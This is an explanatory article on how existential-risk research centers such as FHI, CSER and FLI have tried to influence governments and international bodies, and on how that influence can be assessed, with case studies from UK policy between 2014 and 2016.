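# Influence of existential-risk research centers on governments and international bodies

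## What are existential-risk research centers, and how do they reach governments?

Existential-risk research centers are organizations that study how humanity might go extinct, or suffer a collapse from which it never recovers, and how to prevent either. Their usual subjects are engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and extreme climate change. Their staff are mostly academics, from philosophers to computer scientists, and even the larger centers have employed only a few dozen people at a time. Since about 2014 the centers have also tried to influence policy, mainly in the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United Nations and the United States.

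Concern about existential risk predates the centers. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace it from novelists who imagined the end of the world, through scientists of the 19th and 20th centuries, to a group of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to radically enhance human beings). Around the start of this century, that group began to fear that uncontrolled AI would destroy the future they wanted, and a research field formed around them. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, later brought in money and researchers. Others joined who agreed about the danger but not about the philosophy. Beard and Hobson think the field's strong, "arguably disproportionate" focus on AI and biotechnology still reflects this early history. Officials who ask these centers for advice are therefore consulting people who already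 have priorities.

### The organizations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blames university bureaucracy, but he was a long-serving researcher there and warns that the history is not unbiased.

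Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Martin Rees, an astronomer and member of the House of Lords. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015, according to the center's *About us* page. CSER is now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, a larger Cambridge body launched in 2023, which listed it in 2026 as one of three research centers.

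The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, is a non-profit that campaigns openly and is not part of any university. It held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014, according to its *Our history* page, and remains active. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry names five founders, including the physicist Max Tegmark and, again, Tallinn. FLI's *About us* page describes a full-time staff of more than 20, most of them in policy, outreach or grantmaking. Outside policy circles, FLI is probably best known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI models larger than GPT-4.

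Several smaller bodies grew up beside these three, with policy as their main business:

- The Global Priorities Project worked on how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA, formed it with FHI in 2014 and absorbed it again in 2016. Readers often confuse it with the Global Priorities Institute, a separate academic body at Oxford that closed in July 2025.
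- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), formerly Alpenglow, is an independent think tank in Whitehall, the government district of London. CLTR's *About* page gives its current focus as AI and biological risks, and leaves nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts to others.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2017 as a program inside FHI under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It became FHI's largest team, then left Oxford in 2021 to become independent and escape the faculty's restrictions.
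- The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance opened in Geneva in 2021 to work with diplomats and UN staff.

These organizations overlap a good deal. Tallinn helped to found two of them, FHI staff helped to start three others, and researchers from different organizations often write together. The same recommendation from several of them to a government is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks.

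### Existential, global catastrophic and extreme risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page for donors omits the second part of this definition. It describes only a threat to the existence of the whole species, which would leave out a civilization that survives but is permanently ruined.

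A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Researchers have not agreed on how severe the harm must be. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a CSER submission to a House of Lords committee by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, reports that some key works set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity and others at 10 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the first threshold is about 80 times the second. Covid-19 arguably meets the lower one, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021.

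Extreme risk is the loosest of the three terms. Avin and colleagues use it for global catastrophic and existential risks together. In UK policy it more broadly means high-impact events that damage many parts of society, and most of these events would not threaten human survival. The term has the UK meaning here.

A pandemic that kills 1% of people everywhere shows why the choice matters. It would kill about 80 million people, some 700,000 of them in the UK. That makes it an extreme risk, and a global catastrophic risk under the lower threshold but not the higher one. It isn't an existential risk, at least not directly, because 99% of humanity would survive. It also has a precedent in the 1918 influenza, which probably killed a similar or larger share of the world's population. A government preparing for such a pandemic knows roughly what to buy: disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective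 equipment, vaccine contracts and spare hospital capacity.

Spare hospital beds would be of little use in a pandemic that kills everyone. The measures that might help mostly aim to stop anyone from making or releasing such a pathogen, for example through laboratory controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and a stronger ban on biological weapons. Many of these measures need other countries to agree.

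The justification changes too. Suppose, for illustration, that the pandemic that kills 1% of people has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and the extinction pandemic a 1-in-100,000 chance. For the UK, the expected loss is about 7,000 lives a year from the milder pandemic and about 700 from extinction. If protection against each costs about the same, an official who counts only people now living in Britain should spend more on the milder one. Counting everyone alive in the world doesn't change the ranking, because the expected losses are then about 800,000 and 80,000 lives a year. Preventing extinction takes priority only if the official also gives substantial weight to the future generations who would never be born. A minister can therefore fully keep a promise to act on "extreme risk" by preparing for a severe flu pandemic, without accepting the contested view about whose lives count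 that a promise to act on "existential risk" implies.

Avin and colleagues would resist sorting disasters by death toll alone. They recommend that officials ask which critical system a threat breaks, how the damage spreads globally, and why prevention or containment might fail. On this view, the 1% pandemic could become much worse if it also disrupted food or power supplies. This is a fair point, and some measures, especially early detection of new diseases, help against both pandemics. But a government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on outcomes it has never seen.

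The centers argue that governments neglect existential risks partly because urgent matters crowd out important ones, and partly because politicians answer to today's voters, while much of the benefit of prevention goes to foreigners and people not yet born. The public also demands little protection from disasters that nobody alive has experienced.

### How the UK Parliament handles outside advice

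Much of the centers' early policy work took place in London, and it used parts of Parliament that differ greatly in power.

A select committee is a committee of MPs, peers (members of the unelected House of Lords), or both. It chooses a subject, publishes a list of questions and invites anyone to answer in writing. It then questions selected witnesses in person and publishes a report with recommendations. The government replies in writing, normally within about two months, in a document called the government response. The recommendations are not binding, so ministers can accept one, reject it, or state that existing work already covers it, which requires no new action from them.

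An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) sounds similar but has much less standing. It is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest, such as a disease, a country or an industry. It has no formal powers or public funding, and the government has no duty to answer its reports. Because members are busy, an outside organization often supplies the secretariat, the people who arrange meetings, find speakers and draft documents.

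A private member's bill is a proposed law from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill, but ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons, and few such bills pass unless ministers at least tolerate them. Sponsors often introduce one mainly to draw attention to an issue.

### Routes into government

Submitting written evidence to a select committee is the easiest route, because anyone can do it. The CSER submission is typical. It has five authors, answers six of the committee's numbered questions, offers definitions, and makes several recommendations, including regular and transparent horizon scanning (an organized search for emerging threats) across all areas of risk. It also includes a section on global governance that goes beyond what the committee asked. Such a submission can, at most, directly get a recommendation into the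 committee's report, and the government still has to decide whether to accept it and carry it out.

Oral evidence is harder to give, because legislators choose whom to invite. Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers who were invited to present to the UK Parliament, and notes that Dafoe also addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Witnesses can answer doubts immediately, and the exchange usually goes on the public record. But an appearance doesn't show that the audience cared about extinction. In April 2024, for example, Tegmark briefed members of the US House of Representatives' AI task force on deepfakes.

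Governments also hold consultations, in which they publish a plan and ask for comments. By then officials have usually decided to act, so a reply can change the scope or wording of a measure more easily than it can start one. It may also be one of hundreds. In June 2020, while the European Commission was preparing its AI rules, FLI tried to give its view more weight with an open letter, signed by more than 120 people, that asked the Commission to consider what AI might be able to do in future.

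A policy brief can raise a subject that no official has asked about, and officials are free to ignore it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, argues for a US law that would require independent safety tests before companies use or release certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on UK resilience from CLTR, had authors from both FHI and CSER. Sandberg records that a UK minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favorably in a speech. The mention is decent evidence that the report reached the minister's office, but not that the government did anything differently.

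Advisers who sit on an expert body can help write an official text, which outside commentators can't do. But they have to compromise with the other members, and the sponsoring government or agency can still shelve the result. The Future of Life Institute was a civil-society "co-champion" for the AI recommendation in the UN Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation. The philosopher Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations.

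Some centers have organized the meetings themselves. In 2017 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that it would run the secretariat of a new All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. The group's founders chose this form because it offered direct access to political decision-making and independence from the government. Running a secretariat gives a center regular contact with parliamentarians and a large say over what they discuss, but it doesn't guarantee any decisions. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* page lists the group's creation and a CSER-inspired campaign for a Future Generations Bill among the center's significant effects on policy, though neither is itself a change in law, spending or official duties.

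The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used the same approach on a larger scale. According to its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026), it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations on a binding treaty. Such events can produce public commitments, though probably mostly from governments that already agree.

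Private briefings can be more useful to an official than any of this, because they can address the exact decision the official faces at the time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which supplied tailored analysis to officials from several governments. CSER staff have also met civil servants directly. Such contacts leave little public record, so outsiders often have only the adviser's account of what happened.

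Finally, centers can reach governments through researchers who go to work in them. Several junior FHI researchers took secondments (temporary postings) in government to advise on technology policy, and CLTR describes its expertise as "extra hands" for officials. A researcher inside a ministry can draft the guidance or budget request that outsiders can only recommend. But that person now works for ministers and must follow their priorities, and it is hard to separate the center's influence from the employee's own. Existing officials can also get help using research. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), a job notice from CSER, describes a program with national research funding that will help civil servants find and use academic work.

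## How can anyone tell whether advice changed policy?

A minister may quote a center's report in a speech, or Parliament may pass a law that the report proposed. Both are responses to advice, but only the law is binding. Responses fall on a six-step scale from weak to strong, and each step produces a different kind of document.

| Step | What has happened | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Someone in office refers to the risk, the proposal or the center | A speech, a record of a debate, a footnote in an official paper |
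| Official language | An official body adopts the idea as its own view | A committee report, a government strategy, a summit declaration |
| Commitment | A government promises a specific action | A government response or action plan, ideally with a deadline and a responsible department |
| Formal decision | Someone with authority orders the change or pays for it | An act, a regulation, a budget line, the founding document of a new body |
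| Implementation | Officials carry out the decision | Accounts, staff appointments, inspection or audit reports |
| Survival | The measure still operates after a change of government | The current law or budget, and signs of recent activity under the new ministers |

Mention and official language count as agenda-setting, in which decision-makers notice and discuss an issue, whether or not they act. Policy change requires implementation, meaning that a new or altered law, budget, institution, duty or procedure is put into practice. A committee report is official language from legislators, not from the government.

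Advice doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. A private briefing may lead to a new procedure that no minister ever mentions. A measure's survival doesn't prove that it is any good, since governments sometimes keep a useless body because closing it is too much trouble. But if a rival party inherits a measure and keeps funding it, the measure at least no longer depends on the enthusiasm of the ministers who started it.

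Many ideas stall after a government commits to them but before it carries them out. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, weeatquince (2025), a former head of the group's secretariat, warns that a government's promise is not yet a policy change, and that someone has to keep pressing until officials act.

### How problems, proposals and politics meet

In a 1984 book on US federal politics, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. He described three "streams" that flow more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as one the government should fix, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and slowly get one another used to them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, lobbying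 and the public mood. A proposal reaches the agenda when the three streams meet during a "policy window", which is usually brief.

*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that once a problem has policymakers' attention, it is too late to invent a solution. Major proposals take years or decades to mature, while attention moves on quickly, so advocates have to prepare a proposal in advance and wait for policymakers to turn to the problem. Some advice arrives late. *Policy Influence* (Rich, 2009) describes how Paul Weyrich, a US Senate aide, received a careful think-tank analysis of supersonic aircraft in 1971, days after the Senate had voted on them.

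Years of briefings without a visible result may prepare for a later opportunity to change policy, or they may be wasted, and nobody can tell which until an opportunity comes. Even then, much of the change may be due to the event that created the opportunity. A pandemic puts biosecurity on every government's agenda, with or without a center's help. But *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research by Thomas Birkland which found that a disaster's effect depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to use it. A center with a proposal already written could therefore plausibly play a role.

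Later scholars extended Kingdon's model from agendas to decisions. In a version that Signé describes, the first policy window produces only a commitment, and a second round of bargaining among different people determines whether it is carried out. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes how ministers and other political leaders then win votes with concessions and package deals. Academic advisers are rarely present for this bargaining. Parties matter much more in parliamentary systems, such as the UK's, than in the US.

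Researchers can easily fit the model to any outcome afterwards by saying that the streams met if policy changed and failed to meet if it didn't. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg think researchers now have the tools to test the model properly, but warn against using it merely to tell a story.

### Attribution and counterfactual impact

A claim that a group "achieved" a reform raises two separate questions. One is attribution, or how much of the outside work behind the change the group did. The other is counterfactual impact, or how likely it is that the change would not have happened without the group.

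Suppose a government passes a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen their orders. Group A persuaded a select committee to recommend the rule, Group B won over a skeptical minister, and Group C wrote a technical standard that companies could follow. The rule needed all three steps, and nobody else would have taken any of them. If A did 50% of the work, B 30% and C 20%, the credit attributed to them adds up to 100%. But the rule would have failed if any one group had been missing, so each can truthfully claim 100% counterfactual impact, for a total of 300%. A funder who supported all three and added up their claims would count the same rule three times.

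If a trade association would have had a 60% chance of writing an acceptable standard without Group C, then C's counterfactual impact falls to 40%, even though its work and its 20% attribution are unchanged.

Adding up the centers' separate effects can also give too low a total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if only one of them had lived. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero. Similarly, if two centers give a ministry the same good advice, the ministry would still get it if either center were absent, but not if both were. Existential-risk centers share founders, staff and often recommendations, so their combined effect could be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

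Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit. Each participant's share is the amount the result improves when that participant joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. The shares always add up to the total. Groups A, B and C get a third each, because the rule succeeds only when the last of them joins, and each is last in a third of the orders. If a government needs one adviser and three centers could do the job equally well, the government gets 75% of the credit and each center about 8%. The method is hard to apply because someone has to estimate what would have happened under every combination of participants, and no archive contains that information.

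Attribution, as weeatquince defines it, covers only outside actors, so a group could score 100% on a reform that civil servants had mostly designed themselves. Counterfactual impact is hard to express as a single percentage because many reforms would have happened eventually, and the percentage doesn't show the benefit of bringing one forward by, say, three years.

### Methods for judging influence

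Process tracing means reconstructing the events in a single case and testing each piece of evidence against rival explanations. A center's brief can only have shaped a text if it arrived before officials finished writing. Arriving in time proves little, though, because many other submissions probably did too. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as an internal email in which an official tells colleagues to paste in a center's paragraph, is much stronger. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, the absence of such evidence weakens an explanation but doesn't eliminate it. Evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rare.

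Distinctive evidence should raise an observer's estimate of a center's influence much more than generic evidence. Suppose an observer sees a 10% chance that a center's brief shaped a government strategy, then finds an unusual phrase from the brief in the final text. Say the phrase had a 60% chance of appearing if officials used the brief and a 2% chance if they didn't. The odds of influence then rise thirtyfold, from 1:9 to 30:9, which raises the probability to about 77%. If officials use the phrase all the time, the two chances might be 90% and 60%, and the probability rises only to about 14%.

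Evaluators choose these percentages themselves, and *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) discusses how they succumb to confirmation bias. They can also make the opposite mistake of treating every rival explanation as a refutation. *2019 Addendum* (Collier, 2019), a note to an earlier guide to process tracing, acknowledges that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. For example, a scandal and a center's brief may both have influenced a minister. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group considers the method well suited to research and advocacy, which are hard to study with experiments, but not a solution to every problem.

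Comparing the wording of a proposal with the final text takes relatively little work, and anyone can check the result. It works best with several dated drafts and a proposal that nobody else was making. Otherwise, the center and the officials may both have copied an older source. Officials can also adopt a center's vocabulary without the substance. If they adopt the substance in their own words, the comparison won't detect it.

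Interviews can provide evidence of influence, because officials know what they read and whom they called. But memories fade, staff change jobs, and an official who likes a researcher will probably overstate that researcher's influence. A good interviewer asks what the department was planning before the advice came, and doesn't name the center before the official does.

Self-assessment draws on knowledge that outsiders lack, including knowledge of private meetings and failed attempts, but the assessors are judging their own work. Reassessing the claims later helps a little. weeatquince went back to the APPG secretariat's claims after several years and lowered some of the scores.

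Countries where no center was active offer a rough check on all these methods. If they adopted the same measure at about the same time, a center was probably not essential elsewhere. There are few such comparisons, though, and they are imperfect because centers tend to work where officials are already willing to listen, and governments copy one another. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) argue in *Clearing the fog* that this kind of counterfactual analysis can't capture the many factors behind a policy change, and they prefer to test whether a clearly defined process took place. That seems right for the main evidence, but a process that looks convincing in one country should still raise doubts if other countries reached the same result without it.

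### How often governments follow committees

An implemented recommendation is impressive only if governments usually ignore recommendations. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell published the best-known estimate of how often the UK government follows them in a 2013 *Parliamentary Affairs* article on seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. They separated the committees' reports into individual recommendations, noted how large a change each one involved, and read the government's replies to see which ones ministers had accepted. Then they looked for evidence of what the government had done and interviewed people on both sides. The government had accepted about 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed, but about a third of those for significant change also succeeded.

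So a center that points to one implemented committee recommendation hasn't shown anything unusual. The center's own proposals are less likely to succeed, since the committee has to adopt them first. If committees adopted one in five of the proposals they received (an invented figure) and governments implemented 40% of those, about 8% of a center's proposals would succeed this way.

The 40% figure doesn't measure how much committees influenced the government, let alone how much their witnesses did. It includes some recommendations to do what a department already planned, and it leaves out influence that needs no recommendation, such as when a department fixes a problem because it expects hard questions about it. Benton and Russell thought such effects were important.

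The figure also covers Commons committees in a period that ended in 2010. Caygill later extended this research to the Lords, but for reviews of laws already in force. An inquiry's subject matters too. Birkett, in *Influencing the Penal Agenda?*, found that the Commons Justice Committee of 2010–15 had more influence through niche inquiries than on flagship policy. This may have helped the centers while extreme risk was a niche subject, but it may work against them on AI now that ministers care a great deal about it.

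### Why the record is biased

Most of the available evidence comes from people who want to believe the advice changed policy. Centers publish their successes and seldom list the briefs that officials ignored, so readers can't tell what share of attempts succeeded.

Fundraising makes it harder to tell whether advice changed policy. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson reports that one think tank director told him in an interview that measuring influence was "virtually impossible", but that directors often claim enormous influence to donors, citing press mentions, downloads and appearances before committees. Those numbers measure activity, not what policymakers decided. According to the University of Western Ontario, Abelson's own research found that think tanks had less influence than their visibility suggests. Weeatquince writes that policy groups in effective altruism often make the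 same mistake of counting activity, such as meetings and newspaper mentions, as impact. He thinks funders should do more to demand better reports.

Parliamentary committees can become much more visible without clear evidence that their influence has grown. Press mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012, according to Civil Service World's *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees*. But the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* found it less clear that committees' higher profile in those years had increased their impact on government.

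Officials' thanks are weak evidence too, because a department that has consulted 50 organizations will usually thank all 50 out of courtesy. When a policy is popular, ministers would rather present it as their own, so a missing acknowledgment doesn't prove that a center had no effect.

Much of the evidence is secret. The UK's main ranking of national risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, and outsiders can read only a shorter public version, the National Risk Register. Government files normally reach the National Archives after about 20 years, so historians must wait until around 2040 for most of the papers on Covid-19. Until such files are released, outsiders can't easily tell whether a center changed a classified plan.

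## Did the first policy briefs and testimony get into official documents?

Anyone can check the centers' earliest policy work, from 2014 to 2018, because both the researchers' advice and the official reports that used it are public.

Much of the work came from the Global Priorities Project, a short-lived Oxford group that compared priorities as different as education, health, enterprise and future generations. Its members usually wrote with colleagues from FHI and CSER, so it makes little sense to credit the project separately.

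### A brief on four technologies

In September 2014 the project and its partners set out their case in *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 12-page policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute. Its authors were Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead, Toby Ord and William MacAskill of Oxford; Owen Cotton-Barratt and Niel Bowerman of the project; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER.

They picked four technologies. Synthetic biology could let someone design a germ that is highly lethal, highly infectious and slow to cause symptoms, properties that occur separately in nature. Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the Earth's climate, could let a single country cause drought or ozone loss elsewhere. Distributed manufacturing, of which 3D printing is an early form, could let people make weapons outside the factories that governments control. Artificial general intelligence, a system that can think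 and plan in every domain that humans can, could give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, or do great damage by accident.

The paper gives four reasons to expect too little protection against global catastrophes. The centers usually give two of them, that the risks have no precedent and that future generations have no vote. The other two come from economics. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good that benefits everyone no matter who pays, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. And the costs of regulation fall on a few industries, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread across everyone and are invisible when the rules work.

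They also estimate what protection is worth. World output was then about $70 trillion a year, and at a 3% discount rate all future output has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. They assume a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe this century, or about 0.1% a year, and suppose that it would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is then 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% comes from a poll of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a neutral sample. Even if that estimate is right, $200 billion is the value of removing the whole risk. The brief doesn't estimate how much of the risk any of its proposals would remove, which a finance ministry would want to know before spending anything.

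There are 16 proposals:

- To learn more, governments could pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, add these risks to horizon scanning and risk registers, and commission an independent review like the Stern Review, the UK government's study of the economics of climate change.
- To build safer institutions, they could make governance bodies answer to the needs of future generations, encourage a safety culture like the nuclear industry's, open an anonymous line for scientists to report concerns, and require institutes doing dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents.
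- In the longer term, they could give one body oversight of public funding for the riskiest research, register everyone who works in especially dangerous fields, and make DNA synthesis companies screen orders and verify customers. They could also offer developing countries safe technology in return for monitoring, copy a US intelligence program for forecasting world events, fund broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs, subsidize safe virtual environments for testing AI, install early-warning systems for biological threats, and write emergency plans for the most extreme scenarios.

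The brief presented the list as a starting point, and no government adopted all of it. Some of the items predated the brief. The US government, for instance, had published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. The UK issued its own voluntary guidance in October 2024, but this is very weak evidence that the brief had any effect, because the guidance came ten years later and the idea wasn't new in 2014.

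### The Chief Scientific Adviser's report

The brief's argument reached an official publication within two months. In November 2014 Sir Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, issued his first annual report, on innovation and risk. The first of its two volumes gives Walport's own view. The second collects evidence from outside experts, with a notice at the front that their contributions don't represent the policy of any government. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) is chapter 10 of the second volume, and some of its passages match the brief almost word for word.

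Beckstead and Ord begin by arguing that human technology is a bigger threat than nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be under 2%, so the natural risk is probably lower. The same argument doesn't work for nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century and nearly caused a catastrophe during the Cuban missile crisis. On AI, they cite a survey in which the median researcher gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would end in existential catastrophe, but point out that only 29 of 100 people replied and that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting. They also report that a 2009 panel of leading AI researchers was skeptical of such outcomes.

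Their requests were much milder than the brief's list. They asked government to consider these risks in horizon scanning, foresight programs, risk assessments and policy research, but did not ask for compulsory insurance, DNA screening or the register of researchers.

Walport and Craig (2014) gave the chapter one paragraph in *Innovation*, the adviser's own volume. They first warn that "We should be careful of the 'Pandora's box' argument", meaning the claim that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They then name Beckstead and Ord, describe the subject as a "very narrow class of risk", and agree that in such cases "we must constantly scan the horizon". They end by saying that people opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire.

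None of the adviser's calls for action concerns existential risk. The adviser wanted the National Risk Register developed further, but as a guide to investment in infrastructure and resilience. The adviser also called on officials to weigh the costs of inaction and on regulators to answer for what they stop as well as what they allow. In the adviser's volume, Walport and Craig thought it meaningless to ask whether a whole technology is good or bad, and wanted debate about specific uses. The September brief, by contrast, had urged governments to treat unprecedented technological risks as a single class.

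The chapter was mentioned, and its request on horizon scanning arguably reached official language. That request was the easiest to grant, because the government already had a horizon-scanning program. A case study in the evidence volume may also have had some influence. In it, Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER noted that a single nation could decide to deploy geoengineering, and Walport and Craig use geoengineering as their clear example of a technology that needs international decisions. But the Royal Society had published a well-known report on geoengineering in 2009, and a chief scientific adviser would have known the example without the case study.

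The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the adviser's report had "included a chapter on existential risk". This was true of the evidence volume, but the announcement left out the adviser's reservations. The Royal Society of Biology's news item *Innovation and GM* (2014) highlighted the Pandora's box warning. An official who read only the short volume would probably have become more wary of arguments about extinction.

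### Finland's report on diplomacy

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs paid for the Global Priorities Project's most ambitious publication, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017), and hosted one of its workshops in Helsinki. The publication came out under the project's name, although the Centre for Effective Altruism had absorbed the project the year before.

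The team began with 107 ideas from experts, scored them for difficulty, value and existing effort, and cut the list to 17, then six, then three. In the last round, after feedback at a workshop, the team dropped a proposal to greatly increase funding for existential-risk research, which would have benefited the centers.

The first of the three recommendations concerns solar radiation management, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles in the upper atmosphere. Farquhar and colleagues wanted diplomats to learn about it and eventually agree on research rules that would allow harmless experiments but not risky ones. Their main worry about its use was that it might stop suddenly. If a thick layer of particles had been masking years of warming and a war interrupted the program for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. Governments have since agreed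 on little. Switzerland submitted proposals on the subject to the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 but withdrew them both times for lack of consensus. Nothing links the Swiss initiative to the Finnish-funded report, and geoengineering researchers had been calling for such rules for years.

Second, the team recommended international plans and exercises for a severe engineered pandemic. Existing plans mostly dealt with natural outbreaks in one country or region, and those that covered deliberate attacks tended to assume known germs such as plague or smallpox. Similar exercises followed. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had former US officials respond to a fictional engineered virus, and in 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran an international exercise about an engineered strain of monkeypox. But private organizations ran both,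 and they didn't need the idea from Oxford, since Johns Hopkins had helped to stage a smallpox exercise in 2001. Farquhar and colleagues thank Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins center, for comments, so the center may have influenced their recommendation rather than the reverse.

The last recommendation was to build international attention to existential risk. The options ranged from a General Assembly resolution and training courses for diplomats to a commissioner for future generations and a dedicated UN office. The team thought every option could succeed and still "lead to no tangible results", and warned that too many reports "end up gathering dust in cabinets". UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but this was seven years later, after a pandemic, and many other groups had campaigned for it.

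So the report itself ranks at the lowest level of influence. Paying for a study doesn't commit a ministry to its recommendations, and no Finnish law, budget or procedure is known to have come from this one. Finland was also a receptive audience because its parliament already had a committee for the future.

One of the project's more original ideas was not among the final three. *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis*, a 2016 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, had developed the 2014 insurance proposal for "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a germ new abilities, such as spreading through the air. The principle is that whoever funds an experiment should pay the expected cost of an accident to everyone else. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, so if a government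 values each life at £2 million, the research budget should include a £200 million charge. Few laboratories could pay that, so they would have to choose safer experiments or show that their risk was far lower.

The scheme's obvious weakness is that somebody has to agree on the 1-in-100,000 figure. Insurers would also struggle to cover a real pandemic. The World Bank's 2016 pandemic facility, which Farquhar and colleagues discuss, offered $500 million of insurance, while response and recovery after the West African Ebola epidemic cost $7 billion. They dropped the idea for other reasons, though they still found it plausible. They thought it was a matter for the synthetic biology community, and the US biosecurity board that had been reviewing the research had finished its work. When the US government resumed funding for such experiments in December 2017, it required an extra review of each project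 but did not require insurance.

### The Commons inquiry on robotics and AI

The centers did better in Parliament, at least formally. In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI, and received 67 written submissions. In one of them, FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI jointly proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, named after Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, which led to a law and a regulator.

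Cotton-Barratt appeared in person on 24 May. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), he told MPs that the average expert saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He said it was too early for legislators to settle the long-term questions, but that rules for today's systems should still work if the systems became radically more capable. He also called for research into keeping powerful AI aligned with human interests. The MPs were friendly, though they repeatedly mentioned films such as *Terminator*, and the chair had earlier steered the session away from what she called "the apocalyptic abyss".

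The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), published that October, cites him repeatedly, but mostly on near-term matters such as why nobody fully understood how a computer had beaten the world's best Go player, the need for transparent decisions, and the privacy of medical records. On general AI, the committee noted a "continuing debate" about when it might arrive and whether it was even possible. It quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking, FLI's Max Tegmark and others that dismissing the idea could be "our worst mistake ever", but made no recommendation about general AI. Its conclusions list verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the key ethical issues. In WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair stressed that current AI had "narrow and specific roles".

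The committee's conclusions echoed Cotton-Barratt's wording. He had said that the UK was "world-leading" in this research and had "the intellectual leadership". The committee concluded that the UK was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and could provide "global intellectual leadership". It credits him with both phrases earlier in the report, so this is about as clear a case of textual influence as the record offers. However, the MPs extended his praise from research on AI's long-term impacts to British thinking about all of AI's implications.

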